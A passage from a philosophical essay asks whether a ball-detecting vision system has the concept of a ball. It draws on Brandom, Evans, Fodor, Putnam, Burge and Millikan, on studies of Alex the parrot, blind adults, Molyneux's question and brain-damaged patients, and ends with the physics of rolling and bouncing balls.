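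Inferential role might also settle which link in the causal chain a report is about. A trained physicist can look at a hooked vapour trail in a cloud chamber and report a mu-meson, a kind of subatomic particle. The particle, the trail and the image on the physicist's retina are all causes of the report. According to Brandom, the report is about the particle because of what the physicist would infer from it. For example, the physicist would infer that the thing is much smaller than a finger, which isn't true of the trail. Similarly, if a robot inferred from its signal that the object had a far side, we would have a reason to say that the signal was about a ball rather than a pattern of pixels. We don't have this reason with a stand-alone detector, because it makes no inferences.

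ARTEMIS as a whole comes slightly closer to having the concept. Its height check resembles inferring "it isn't a ball" from "it's up in the air", and its tracker's predictions resemble conclusions about where the ball has gone. Brandom can't easily dismiss these as mechanical steps that fall short of real inference. In his account, a child first learns to say "green" when it sees green things, then learns that it may go on to say "coloured" but not "red". He says that this later training also consists in acquiring reliable responses, now to utterances. If inference starts out as responses like these, a machine could acquire it. ARTEMIS falls short because it can take very few such steps and can't defend any of them when challenged.

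Brandom compares a two-year-old who says "The house is on fire" with a five-year-old who says the same. We don't take the younger child to be claiming anything, but we ask the older one how she knows and what we should do about it. Brandom thinks the community decides how many moves a speaker must be able to make before we treat her this way, much as it decides at what age a signature on a mortgage becomes binding. Some seventeen-year-olds understand mortgages better than some twenty-two-year-olds, but a community that holds only the older ones to their signatures isn't getting some hidden fact wrong.

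Brandom requires speakers to be good enough at living up to the responsibilities that come with making claims, so a detector would not gain the concept of a ball merely because people started treating its boxes as claims. A detector that could only return another box when asked for its evidence would not meet this requirement. But the requirement makes having the concept depend again on what the speaker can do, rather than on how the community treats it, and "good enough" remains undefined.

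### Sorting chicks

Hatcheries employ people to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch. The differences are tiny, and *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick's rear end and just see that it is male or female. One sexer in Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* sorted as many as 1,500 birds an hour.

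Chick sexers plainly have the concept *female*, though they can't say how they recognise a female chick. Brandom's theory can accommodate them because it doesn't require a reason drawn from the chick's appearance. A sexer knows that a female chick isn't male and will grow up to lay eggs. If someone challenges a judgement, the sexer can point to a good track record, and Brandom accepts that kind of support for ordinary reports of colour too. Horsey questions whether these experts are unusual, and most of us couldn't say how we recognise a ball across a park.

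A trainee could learn to put chicks into the left or right bin without ever hearing that the bins have anything to do with sex. If the trainee and the expert sorted every chick alike, no sorting test could distinguish them, but only the expert would be judging that a chick is female. Colin Allen and Marc Hauser made this point in 1991, in response to the pigeon experiments, using the example of people who learn to pick out distributors from a heap of car parts by shape. *What Frege asked Alex the parrot* (Nelson, 2019) quotes their conclusion that this ability wouldn't be enough for having the concept of a distributor.

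The trainee has many other concepts, including *chick*, *bin* and "the sort that goes on the left", and could ask what the sorting is for, whereas a ball detector may have no concepts at all. The example shows that being able to sort female chicks isn't enough for having the concept *female*, but it doesn't show that somebody could sort chicks without using any concepts. We therefore need a different argument for the detector.

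### Broken cups and broken balls

Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of test, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that this is a ball and that the cup is broken must also be able to think that the ball is broken. In general, a thinker who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. The thinker doesn't have to believe the new thoughts, only to be able to have them.

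The constraint rests on the idea that thoughts have parts. If someone could think that the cup was broken but couldn't consider whether anything else was, we would have little reason to say that they were applying a concept of being broken to a cup. They might just have a single response to broken cups that has no parts.

A detector with only one class has nothing to recombine. In a sense it passes the test, because the test covers only the concepts a thinker already has, and this detector has at most one. But its output may not have parts at all. It marks a place only when it marks a ball there, so "ball, there" could be a single signal for each place, with no separate component that means "ball".

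Detectors trained on COCO usually have eighty classes, including "sports ball", "cup" and "orange". Such a detector can mark a ball on the left and a cup on the right, or the other way round. Class and place vary independently, which is a real but very limited form of recombination. The detector can't also combine these classes with "broken", because it has no output for that property. Engineers could add the classes "broken cup" and "broken ball", but the network could learn either one without the other, so success with broken cups would give us no reason to expect success with broken balls.

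A detector that also reports an object's condition, such as broken, wet or upside down, is better built with one set of outputs for the class and another for the condition. With eighty classes and ten conditions, this takes 80 + 10 = 90 outputs, whereas a separate label for every combination would take 80 × 10 = 800. The network can also produce the pair "ball" and "broken" even if all the broken things in its training pictures were cups. Only an experiment could show whether it would produce that pair correctly.

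Even this network would call a ball broken only in response to a picture, whereas a person looking at an intact ball can imagine it broken or worry about the one at home. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Elisabeth Camp holds that a thinker has concepts if it can recombine its representations to form many of the possible thoughts, and can have those thoughts when it isn't directly confronted with what they represent.

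Camp's "many" is deliberately weaker than Evans's "every". Even people may not be able to make sense of every combination, and an animal might recombine ideas about food and places but not about food and rank. In *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, Danón (2022) distinguishes four kinds of recombination and argues that various animals show one or another of them, at least in some contexts. If generality comes in degrees, the eighty-class detector has a little of it and the one-class detector has practically none. Both depend heavily on the present picture. ARTEMIS's tracker depends on it a little less, because it can follow a hidden ball, but it needs to have seen the ball recently.

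Quilty-Dunn denies that having a concept requires this freedom. He holds that a concept is a certain kind of representation, and that having one doesn't in principle require any particular mental ability. He argues that perception already represents objects in a structured, conceptual form, and that creatures develop such representations before they can use them in inference. If he is right, step 3 of Brandom's argument is false. Whether a detector has the concept of a ball would then depend on the form of the representations inside the network. Its output pairs a place with a class, which looks a little like a subject and a predicate, but engineers chose that format, so we couldn't use it to tell what form the internal representations take.

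### A parrot that answers questions

Step 2 is false of at least one parrot if Irene Pepperberg is right about Alex, the African grey she worked with for thirty years. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)* (1987), Pepperberg reports showing him pairs of objects and asking "What's same?" or "What's different?" He answered "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for matter. By then he had learned English labels for more than 80 objects.

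Alex, a real parrot, doesn't refute Brandom, whose parrot is imaginary and can only say "That's red". Wanderer (2008), in *Parrots*, explains that the comparison is meant to bring out what we rely on when we treat someone as understanding what they say, not to list the failings of animals. A real parrot might have what we rely on.

Newen and Bartels think that Alex did have concepts. Their *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007) looks for a standard between granting animals full beliefs and denying them concepts entirely. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* restates two of its requirements, using the example of red. An animal has the concept only if

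- something besides the redness itself determines that the animal attends to the colour of a red square and not to some other property, such as its shape;
- the animal represents red as a colour.

Alex met both requirements for green. He answered "green" when asked "What color?" about a round green object, and "round" when asked "What shape?" about the same object, so his answer couldn't have depended on the object alone.

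*Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion* says that extra information doesn't count if it merely switches between one path and another. The information has to stand for a category. A robot that met this standard for balls might be able to treat the same object as a kind of toy when asked what to give a child, and as a round thing when asked what would roll off the table. An ordinary ball detector has no way to receive such questions. ARTEMIS does use extra information when it checks for green turf around a supposed ball, but that check seems to be exactly the kind of switch the paper rules out.

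Marchi and Newen (2024), in *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files*, argue that recognition is not enough for having a concept. If it were, they say, having a concept would be no different from the selective responses of many simple, inflexible organisms and machines. They compare a concept to a file of information about a kind of thing, including how it looks, how it feels to hold and what people say about it, together with a system that organises the file. On their account, a robot with the concept of a ball must also be able to tell balls apart from a rich range of alternatives and behave towards them in flexible but systematic ways. A detector trained only to find footballs on grass clearly fails this standard. Marchi and Newen ask only for "enough" information, so it is less clear how much a file needs to count as a concept.

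Nelson doubts that Alex's answers about colour and shape would satisfy Brandom. They show that Alex could apply two labels to one object, but not that he knew what either label implied or excluded. Nelson thinks Alex's counting is better evidence, for a reason that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pack of cards and asks "How many?", you can't answer until you know whether to count cards, suits or packs. A number therefore says something about a concept. "There are two *F*s" means that

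∃*x* ∃*y* ( *Fx* ∧ *Fy* ∧ *x* ≠ *y* ∧ ∀*z* ( *Fz* → *z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y* ) )

In words, some *x* and some *y* are both *F*, they are different things, and anything that is *F* is one or the other. Nelson says that Alex didn't need to know any logic to answer correctly, but did have to grasp the connection between the number and the kind of thing he was counting.

In early tests, Alex labelled sets of up to six objects with 78.9% accuracy. Some young children who can answer "How many marbles?" fail when someone asks them to hand over that many, which suggests they have learned when to say the number but not what follows from it. Pepperberg checked whether Alex had the same gap by reversing the question. She showed him a mix of objects and asked, for instance, which colour there were five of. He was right 87.9% of the time without any training for this. When there was no set of five, he began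 answering "none", though nobody had taught him to use the word that way.

But a program that counts a detector's boxes is easy to write. It could answer "How many balls?" and, if the detector has eighty classes, "How many cups?" or "What are there five of?" By Nelson's reasoning, the program would seem to grasp the connection between a number and a concept. Either the inferential standard is much easier to meet than Brandom supposes or, as seems more likely, correct answers to such questions aren't enough to meet it. Alex impresses us because he could answer the reversed question without training, whereas the program answers only the questions that someone has written code for.

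### Babies and the missing list of inferences

If having a concept means being able to give and ask for reasons in words, babies have no concepts. Some philosophers accept this, but Khalidi (2023) points out in *Concepts* that developmental psychologists regularly credit infants with concepts on fairly slight evidence. In one experiment, three-month-olds looked longer when someone reached a goal inefficiently rather than efficiently. The researchers concluded that the infants had the concepts of cause, cost and goal, but admitted that they didn't know how richly the infants represented any of these.

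Khalidi sees two good reasons for this generosity. Babies live in the same world as adults and deal with the same things. They are also developing the adult concepts, so it is convenient to say that a child has the concept of an animal but doesn't know much about animals yet. These reasons give only partial support for saying that a detector has the concept of a ball but doesn't know much about balls. The first applies to some extent, since the detector was trained on pictures of real balls. The second doesn't apply, because the detector's weights are fixed and so it isn't developing towards the adult concept.

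*The Nonlinguistic Mind*, a thesis on animal cognition, objects that theories which make concepts depend on language can't explain how anyone first acquires one. Brandom tries to explain this with a story about a child learning "green". The child first makes the noises, then learns the moves between them, and at some point adults begin to hold it to what it says. He adds that "light dawns slowly over the whole". The story explains how a child could become a speaker who gives reasons, but it doesn't explain the child's earlier behaviour, such as why it reaches for balls and not oranges when it wants to play.

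The inferential standard also doesn't say which inferences count. If it required all of them, nobody would have the concept of a ball, because nobody can draw every conclusion that follows from something's being a ball. If any one were enough, ARTEMIS would qualify because of its height check. Listing the essential inferences is difficult too, because rugby balls, flat footballs and cannonballs cause the same problems here as they do for definitions.

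Khalidi thinks that no concept has a fixed list of requirements for having it. Having a concept depends on the thinker's history with the thing and their ability to recognise it and reason about it, and there may be borderline cases with no right answer. Consider someone who learned the word "apple" in the normal way but thinks that apples are brown, starchy and grow underground, and can't tell them from potatoes. We wouldn't usually say that this person has the concept of an apple. By contrast, a ball detector can pick out balls but has no beliefs about them. If both recognition and reasoning matter, its complete inability to reason about balls should count heavily against its having the concept, but Khalidi gives no rule for weighing the two.

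### Taking recognition more seriously

Another objection to Brandom's argument is that step 1 groups very different things together. Rust depends on a few chemical conditions, whereas a network that recognises balls has to respond in the same way to thousands of pictures that have almost no pixels in common.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner considers this kind of recognition a substantial achievement. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), he connects it with an old difficulty for empiricists, who held that all our ideas come from experience. John Locke thought that people form a general idea of a triangle from the particular triangles they see. George Berkeley replied that he couldn't form an idea of a triangle that was neither equilateral nor scalene nor any other definite sort. Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks show how such abstraction could work. Some layers detect features,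 and others pool the responses from neighbouring places, so exact position matters less. After many rounds, the network's representation of an object is much less sensitive to differences in place, size and angle. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction.

On this reading, a good ball detector may well have something like an empiricist's general idea of a ball. Whether a particular detector does depends on what it has abstracted. The classifier that labelled a printed baseball "espresso" did so from most angles, so it tolerated changes in viewpoint, but it hadn't abstracted what baseballs have in common. In later work, Buckner argues that to think, machines would need counterparts of faculties such as memory, imagination and attention, as well as abstraction. Brandom could accept everything Buckner says about abstraction and reply that the detector is still only responding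 to balls, however sophisticated its response. They disagree about whether finding what balls have in common is already conceptual thought or just something that conceptual thought draws on.

Ruth Millikan goes further than Buckner and builds her account of concepts on recognition. For her, having a concept means being able to recognise the same individual, stuff or kind when you meet it again. She calls these individuals, stuffs and kinds "substances". *Object Recognition as Classification via Visual Properties* (Giunchiglia and Bagchi, 2021) quotes her explanation that one encounter with a substance teaches you something about what to expect on others, and that this is "no accident but the result of a real connection". Balls seem to qualify as substances, because if one ball rolls, the next probably will too. The connection is that people make balls round so that they will roll and fly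 well.

Millikan's approach avoids several of Brandom's difficulties. A baby or a dog can recognise its mother without being able to give reasons for anything. Millikan doesn't have to say which inferences belong to a concept, because two people can have the same concept even if they recognise the thing in different ways and have different beliefs about it. A blind child and a sighted one can both have the concept of a ball. Rusting iron doesn't count as having a concept, since it isn't iron's function to identify anything.

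Giunchiglia and Bagchi apply these ideas to machine vision. They distinguish substance concepts, which are abilities to recognise things across encounters, from classification concepts, which are abilities to describe those things and sort them into a hierarchy. Their example is a florist wearing smart glasses in a nursery. The glasses record a daisy from the side once and from above another time, and link the two partial views to the same thing. They label it "daisy" and place it among other plants only afterwards. Giunchiglia and Bagchi object that existing vision systems fail to separate the two abilities, because they sort pictures into categories that people have already defined in words.

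They accept that a machine can have a substance concept, so of all these theories, theirs comes closest to supporting the claim that the detector has the concept of a ball. The detector re-identifies balls from many angles. But they also say that a system needs a memory in which a concept can persist and improve from one encounter to the next. For Millikan, too, the point of recognising something again is to use what you learned about it before. A child who has found out that the red ball in the garden is flat won't choose it for the next game. The detector can find that ball a hundred times without any change to its weights.

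## Having the concept without recognising balls

Being able to pick out balls might be necessary for having the concept of a ball, even if it isn't enough. Many people would say that someone who could talk about balls at length but never find one in a room lacked something. Jerry Fodor, however, argued that the ability to recognise things is not part of having any concept, not even the concept of red.

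Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, criticises most twentieth-century philosophers of mind for holding that having a concept means being able to tell the things it covers from everything else, or to draw certain inferences about them, or both. His arguments are therefore aimed at Brandom's inferential standard as well as the recognition standard.

### Balls and burst balls

Philosophers often write concepts in capitals, so BALL is the concept of a ball. With burst balls in place of Fodor's examples, his best-known argument goes like this:

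1. Anyone who can think about balls and about burst things can practically always think about burst balls. The best explanation is that the concept BURST BALL has BURST and BALL as parts.
2. If concepts combine in this way, whatever is essential to a concept must carry over to its combinations.
3. Nobody can recognise every ball in all circumstances. At most, having BALL could require recognising good examples in favourable conditions.
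4. Good examples and favourable conditions don't carry over to combinations.
5. So the ability to recognise balls doesn't carry over, and it isn't essential to BALL.

Nothing in the argument is special to balls, so Fodor applies it to every concept.

He supports the third step with the examples of dogs that died long ago without leaving a trace and dogs so far away that their light will never reach us. If having the concept DOG required being able to tell these dogs from other things, only God would have it.

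Burst balls show why the fourth step is plausible. A good example of a ball is round and firm, and a good example of something burst might be a split water pipe. A typical burst football is slack and dented, with a pinprick in it, so it is a poor example of both. The best conditions for recognising them also differ. A ball is easiest to spot from across the pitch in daylight, but a ball with a slow puncture looks fine from there, and someone has to squeeze it to tell that it is punctured. Fodor's own example is an invented bird, the night-flying bluebird. Daylight is best for seeing that something is blue, but night is best for spotting a night flier. So someone could be excellent at spotting balls and burst things, very bad at spotting burst balls, and still able to think that there is a burst ball in the shed.

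In *The Fodorian Fallacy*, Recanati (2002) rejects the second step. Fodor defended it by considering what would follow if the requirements for having a concept did not carry over to concepts that contain it. Suppose having BALL requires the ability to recognise balls, but having BURST BALL does not. Then somebody could have BURST BALL without having BALL, which is impossible if BALL is part of BURST BALL.

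Recanati agrees that this would be impossible but thinks "carry over" has two meanings. Suppose that having the concept BALL requires R(BALL), the ability to recognise good examples of balls in favourable conditions.

- Simple inheritance: having BURST BALL also requires R(BALL).
- Compositional inheritance: having BURST BALL requires R(BURST BALL), and that ability results from R(BURST) and R(BALL).

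Simple inheritance follows because nobody can have BURST BALL without having BALL, and so without whatever BALL requires. That is enough to rule out the impossible case. Compositional inheritance fails for recognition, because people can have BURST BALL without being able to recognise burst balls. But explaining how concepts combine requires compositional inheritance only for reference, in that what BURST BALL applies to depends on what BURST and BALL apply to. According to Recanati, Fodor shows that compositional inheritance fails and then writes as if simple inheritance had failed.

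Similarly, a brick wall requires bricks that were fired in a kiln, but nobody has to fire the wall itself.

Recanati also reports Fodor's answer, which was that his critics merely stipulate that a complex concept inherits the requirements of its parts, without explaining why, as a theory should. Recanati replies that it inherits them because they are requirements of its parts, and that seems right. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) also concludes that Fodor's attacks rest on fallacies, but still recommends abandoning the idea of a recognitional concept.

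Recanati's reply leaves open whether recognition is essential to any particular concept. He thinks it is essential to WATER, but his argument against Fodor would work even if he were wrong about that.

### Sorting by the wrong thing

Another of Fodor's arguments applies more directly to detectors. In a place where dogs bark and nothing else does, someone who has the concept BARKER but not DOG could sort dogs from everything else without ever thinking of them as dogs. They would miss a silent dog, much as a detector that relies on the colour orange would miss a white football.

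Some pairs of concepts apply to the same things in every possible case. Any closed, straight-sided figure with three angles has three sides, and vice versa, so no drawing could show whether someone sorts by angles or by sides. Fodor concludes that sorting things shows possession of a concept only if the person sorts them according to that concept. Doing so requires already having the concept, so the ability to sort can't explain what having it consists in.

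The argument against defining having BALL as being able to sort balls is convincing, but it doesn't show that people can have BALL without being able to sort balls. Perhaps nobody could have the concept of red without being able to sort red things as red. This would be useless as a definition because it mentions the concept it is supposed to explain, but it could still be true.

Fodor's alternative is that having the concept DOG is just being able to think about dogs "as such". Someone whose grandmother likes dogs best can think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking of them as dogs. On this account, a detector has BALL if it can think about balls as balls, and its recall doesn't matter. The account gives an engineer no way to test whether a machine can do this. Fodor probably would not have minded, since he thought that what a mental state is and how anyone can tell are separate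 questions.

### Elms, beeches and arthritis

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam offered himself as an example of someone who could use a word without recognising what it stood for. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and care whether they are really gold, but most can't test the metal and rely on people who can. The community as a whole can recognise gold, so even members who can't recognise it can use the word. In the same way, Putnam could leave identifying elms to people who know about trees.

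The elm example doesn't fully apply to balls. Putnam says that some words, such as "chair", show no division of labour, and that every speaker must be able to recognise water reliably in normal conditions. "Ball" looks more like "chair" than like "elm". The division of labour does apply to particular kinds of ball. Someone who can't tell a cricket ball from a hockey ball can still wonder what cricket balls cost, and a shopkeeper can answer. But that person can presumably recognise balls in general.

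Putnam says that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, and infers that whatever makes "elm" mean elms is outside his head. If the two concepts were literally the same, he would have two words but only one concept, so he would be a poor example of someone who has the concept ELM but cannot recognise elms.

Tyler Burge avoided this difficulty by applying the idea to thoughts as well as words. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), he imagines a man who has had arthritis for years, knows a good deal about it, and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. As a review of *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it, the man gives up this belief when his doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, and he asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Although he had misunderstood what arthritis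 is, his earlier thoughts were still about arthritis.

Burge then imagines the same man in a community where doctors and other speakers use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In extracts in MIT course notes, Burge says that the man would then lack some, and probably all, of the thoughts about arthritis that he has in the original story. Everything inside him is the same, so the difference must come from how other people use the word.

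The man drops his belief in response to the doctor, which counts against the objection that he had his own broader concept, one that covered thighs, and was mistaken only about which word other people use for it. If that were so, he could have kept his belief and changed the word he used.

Someone who insists that a rugby ball can't be a ball, but accepts correction, is in the same position as Burge's patient. They have the concept BALL but are mistaken about what it covers. There must be a limit to how mistaken someone can be and still have a concept. Khalidi's speaker, who thinks that apples are starchy and grow underground, seems to be past that limit, but we can't tell from Burge's example where it is.

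A detector can't rely on other people the way Putnam and Burge's patient do. During training, a label that contradicts its output changes its weights, which looks a little like a doctor correcting a patient. But the patient drops one belief, keeps the others, and goes on to wonder about his thigh, because he thinks he and the doctor are discussing the same disease. After training, nothing anyone says about balls affects the detector.

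### What blind people know about elephants

People who have been blind from birth have never recognised a ball by sight, yet nobody doubts that they know what balls are. But they can recognise one by holding it, and blind footballers use a ball that rattles so they can find it by ear. The example therefore shows that someone can have the concept without sight, but not that they can have it without any way of recognising balls. Large animals are a better test of whether a concept requires recognition, because few people have felt one all over.

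Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Kim and colleagues compared which animals each person put together. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The last column measures how briefly and uniformly sighted people described their piles, with higher numbers for properties that are easier to put into words.

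| Sorted by | Blind and sighted group averages | Typical sighted person with sighted group | Typical blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although sighted people described it in a word or two and in much the same way. They did best on shape, which sighted people found hardest to describe. If blind people were remembering what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on colour.

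Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. The blind participants' mistakes fit this well. Half said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, a sensible guess about a land mammal. More than half said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. Most sighted participants said that sharks have skin, but the blind participants were closer to the truth, because sharks have scales too fine to see easily. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot and most blind participants chose the giraffe.

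John Locke would have explained the colour result differently. A blind person has felt round things, so "round" connects with something they have experienced, but "white" connects only with other words. Kim and colleagues admit that their data can't fully rule out this explanation.

Even so, blind people can use an object's purpose to reason about its colours. For *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Half were objects whose makers have a reason to use many colours, such as a book of fairy tales. The other half were similar in shape, but their makers have no such reason, as with an instruction manual. Each blind participant's answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at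 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups' average answers closely followed separate ratings of how much having many colours would help the object do its job. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Answers from a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, correlated at about 0.50 with each group's answers, so some of this information is available in text alone.

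Blind people can know a fact about a thing's appearance without using it as sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them. The difference between blind and sighted people is probably smaller for things people can handle, such as balls. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered comparison, blind people mimed less often than sighted people for animals, but equally often for objects they could handle.

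These experiments are strong evidence that someone can know a lot about elephants without being able to recognise one by sight. They are weaker evidence that someone can know this much without being able to recognise one at all, since a blind person might recognise an elephant by its trumpeting. None of the experiments involved people who had no way to recognise the things they were asked about.

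### The globe and the cube

In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked Locke about a man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a globe by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which by looking alone? As *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains, philosophers usually take the question to be whether sight and touch have a common spatial structure. The man has had no chance to learn how a felt globe looks and isn't allowed to infer it, so if he gets the answer right, seeing a globe and feeling one must already have something in common.

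The answer to Molyneux's question doesn't clearly settle whether concepts are innate. Schwenkler (2015), in a commentary on Altieri's paper *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, agrees with Altieri that innate concepts alone don't predict success. Information from sight and touch must also come in a common form or be translated into one automatically.

Richard Held and colleagues tested a version of the question on five patients in India, aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas, and none could make out shapes before treatment. Within 48 hours of the first operation, each patient examined a simple solid shape and then had to choose it from a pair, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

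- When they felt the first shape and then chose by touch, they were right 98% of the time.
- When they saw the first shape and then chose by sight, they were right 92% of the time.
- When they felt the first shape and then chose by sight, they were right 58% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

The researchers later retested three of the patients with new shapes. All three had improved significantly at matching what they felt to what they saw. One improved within five days, with no training beyond everyday use of their sight.

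Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. According to *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, Schwenkler has objected that the patients may not yet have been able to see the shapes as shapes. They could have matched objects by sight using something as simple as the number of lines. In that case they failed because their vision was still poor, and the experiment doesn't show whether sight and touch have anything in common. Held and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, but thought the patients improved too quickly for it, since newly sighted people take months to learn to make sense of a visual scene. The objection is still a good one, because five days might be enough to learn to see simple shapes against a plain white background, even if it isn't enough for a cluttered street.

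Either way, the patients' concepts didn't depend on recognising shapes by sight. A boy who has played with balls for years and then sees one for the first time already knows what a ball is, even if he can't tell by looking that this is one. When he learns to do so, he gains a new way of recognising balls. If each way of recognising balls came with its own concept, he would have had one concept before the operation and two a week later, and would have to discover that both were about the same things. That is possible, but it is simpler to say that he has learned what balls look like.

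### Losing one ability and keeping another

Brain damage can separate abilities that developed together. People with visual agnosia can see but can't recognise objects by sight, though many can identify the same objects by touch. In the 1980s, the psychologists Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch studied a stroke patient known as H.J.A., who could write a detailed description of a carrot from memory but couldn't recognise a drawing of one. A person like this could explain the rules of football and still be unable to recognise the ball without touching it.

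Semantic dementia is almost the opposite. It gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words mean and what things are. Doctors had reported that some patients still used objects well after losing most of their knowledge about them, which would suggest that knowing what a thing is and knowing how to use it are largely independent.

In *The Role of Conceptual Knowledge in Object Use*, Hodges, Bozeat and colleagues (2000) tested how well nine patients could name 20 everyday objects, match them by meaning and show how to use them. The patients solved mechanical problems with unfamiliar tools as well as healthy people did. But they were markedly worse than healthy people at using the familiar objects, and the less they knew about the objects, the worse they did. In a few instances, a patient used an object properly although their knowledge of it was no better than chance. In most of these,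 the object's use was fairly obvious from its appearance or the patient worked it out by trial and error.

The surviving skill is therefore narrower than the early reports suggested, though it may be wider at home than in the laboratory. *The influence of personal familiarity and context on object use*, by Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, starts from reports that patients who fail laboratory tests use some of their own everyday objects normally. For example, a man might be able to use his own kettle but be puzzled by one in a hospital.

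Dividing abilities into knowing about a thing and knowing how to use it is therefore too simple. *Tool use disorders after left brain damage* lists three kinds of knowledge that researchers have proposed to explain tool use: what a tool is for, how to move it, and how its physical properties work. The patients of Hodges and colleagues had kept the third, but it isn't always enough even for a simple gesture. In *Relationship between Object-Related Gestures and the Fractionated Object Knowledge System*, Bartolo, Daumüller and colleagues (2007) found that being able to solve mechanical problems was not sufficient for brain-damaged patients to mime using objects.

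A ball would probably be one of the easier objects for someone with semantic dementia to use, because its shape suggests rolling it. Rolling it back to a grandchild wouldn't show that the person still knew about games or goals, or even knew the word "ball".

### What the separations prove

When someone keeps one ability and loses another, psychologists call this a dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because the lost one may just have been harder. For example, someone with a bad hangover may manage addition but not long division simply because long division is harder. In a double dissociation, one patient keeps the first ability and loses the second, while another does the reverse. This is harder to explain by a difference in difficulty.

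Agnosia and semantic dementia don't quite make a double dissociation between recognition and knowledge. H.J.A. lost the ability to recognise carrots by sight but kept his knowledge of them. The reverse would be someone who recognised carrots perfectly but knew nothing else about them, and nearly all the semantic dementia patients also had trouble naming objects and matching pictures by meaning. A ball detector comes closer to the reverse case than any of these patients does. It shows that a system can sort pictures of balls very well without the rest of what people know about them, although it can't show how human brains divide recognition from knowledge.

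Keeping knowledge after a stroke also doesn't show that someone could have learned it without the ability they lost. H.J.A. spent decades looking at carrots before he lost the ability to recognise them. People blind from birth provide some of the missing evidence, because they learned about elephants without ever seeing one. But they still learned language, and learned about most other things, through touch and hearing.

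Even if further research settled exactly which abilities are separate, we would still have to decide which of them to call knowing what a ball is. Fodor would say that a person with agnosia has the concept BALL because they can think about balls as such. Someone who follows Millikan might agree, but on the grounds that the person can still identify balls by touch. Both views are consistent with what Humphreys and Riddoch observed.

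The experiments give a reason to prefer one use of the word. In semantic dementia, naming, matching and using objects tend to decline together, which suggests that all three depend on the same body of knowledge. Losing only visual recognition does much less damage to what a person can say about an object or do with it once it is in their hands. If "knowing what a ball is" should refer to whatever supports the widest range of things people can do with balls, then the phrase fits that body of knowledge better than it fits visual recognition. But that is a choice about how to use the phrase, and people don't always make it in everyday speech. A teammate could correctly say that a player with agnosia doesn't know a ball when he sees one, and the player's wife could also correctly say that he knows what a ball is.

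## Knowing how balls behave

The player who can't recognise a ball by sight still knows that one will roll off a sloping table. A ball detector can find the ball, but the label "ball" alone doesn't let anyone predict what the ball will do next.

### Two balls on a slope

Imagine two balls that look exactly alike at the top of a 10-degree ramp. One is solid and the other is a thin hollow shell. Someone lets go of both at once, and they roll down without slipping.

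A rolling ball has to spin as well as move forwards, and gravity supplies the energy for both. The hollow ball has all its material far from its centre, which makes it harder to spin for its weight, so less of the energy goes into moving it forwards. Physicists measure how hard an object is to spin by its moment of inertia, which for a ball of mass *m* and radius *r* is *kmr*². The number *k* is 2/5 for a solid ball and 2/3 for a thin shell. On a slope of angle *θ*, the ball's acceleration is

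*a* = *g* sin *θ* / (1 + *k*)

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. This gives 5/7 of *g* sin *θ* for the solid ball and 3/5 for the hollow one, or about 1.22 and 1.02 metres per second squared. A ball that starts from rest takes √(2*d*/*a*) seconds to cover a distance *d*, so the solid ball rolls the first metre in about 1.28 seconds and the hollow one in about 1.40. When the solid ball passes the metre mark, the hollow one is 16 centimetres behind. Mass and radius cancel out, so making either ball heavier or bigger would change nothing.

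A detector shown a photograph of the two balls at the top gives both the same class and nearly the same score, and it continues to do so all the way down. The boxes move apart because the balls do, but each box marks only where a ball is in the current picture.

The same is true of bouncing. Suppose a ball keeps a fraction *e* of its speed each time it hits the ground. The height it reaches depends on the square of its speed, so after *n* bounces from a starting height *h*₀ it rises to

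*h*ₙ = *e*²ⁿ · *h*₀

If *e* is 0.8, the ball keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce, so when dropped from a metre it rises to 64 centimetres and then to 41. A similar-looking ball that kept only half its speed would rise to 25 centimetres and then to 6. The detector labels both "ball" throughout.

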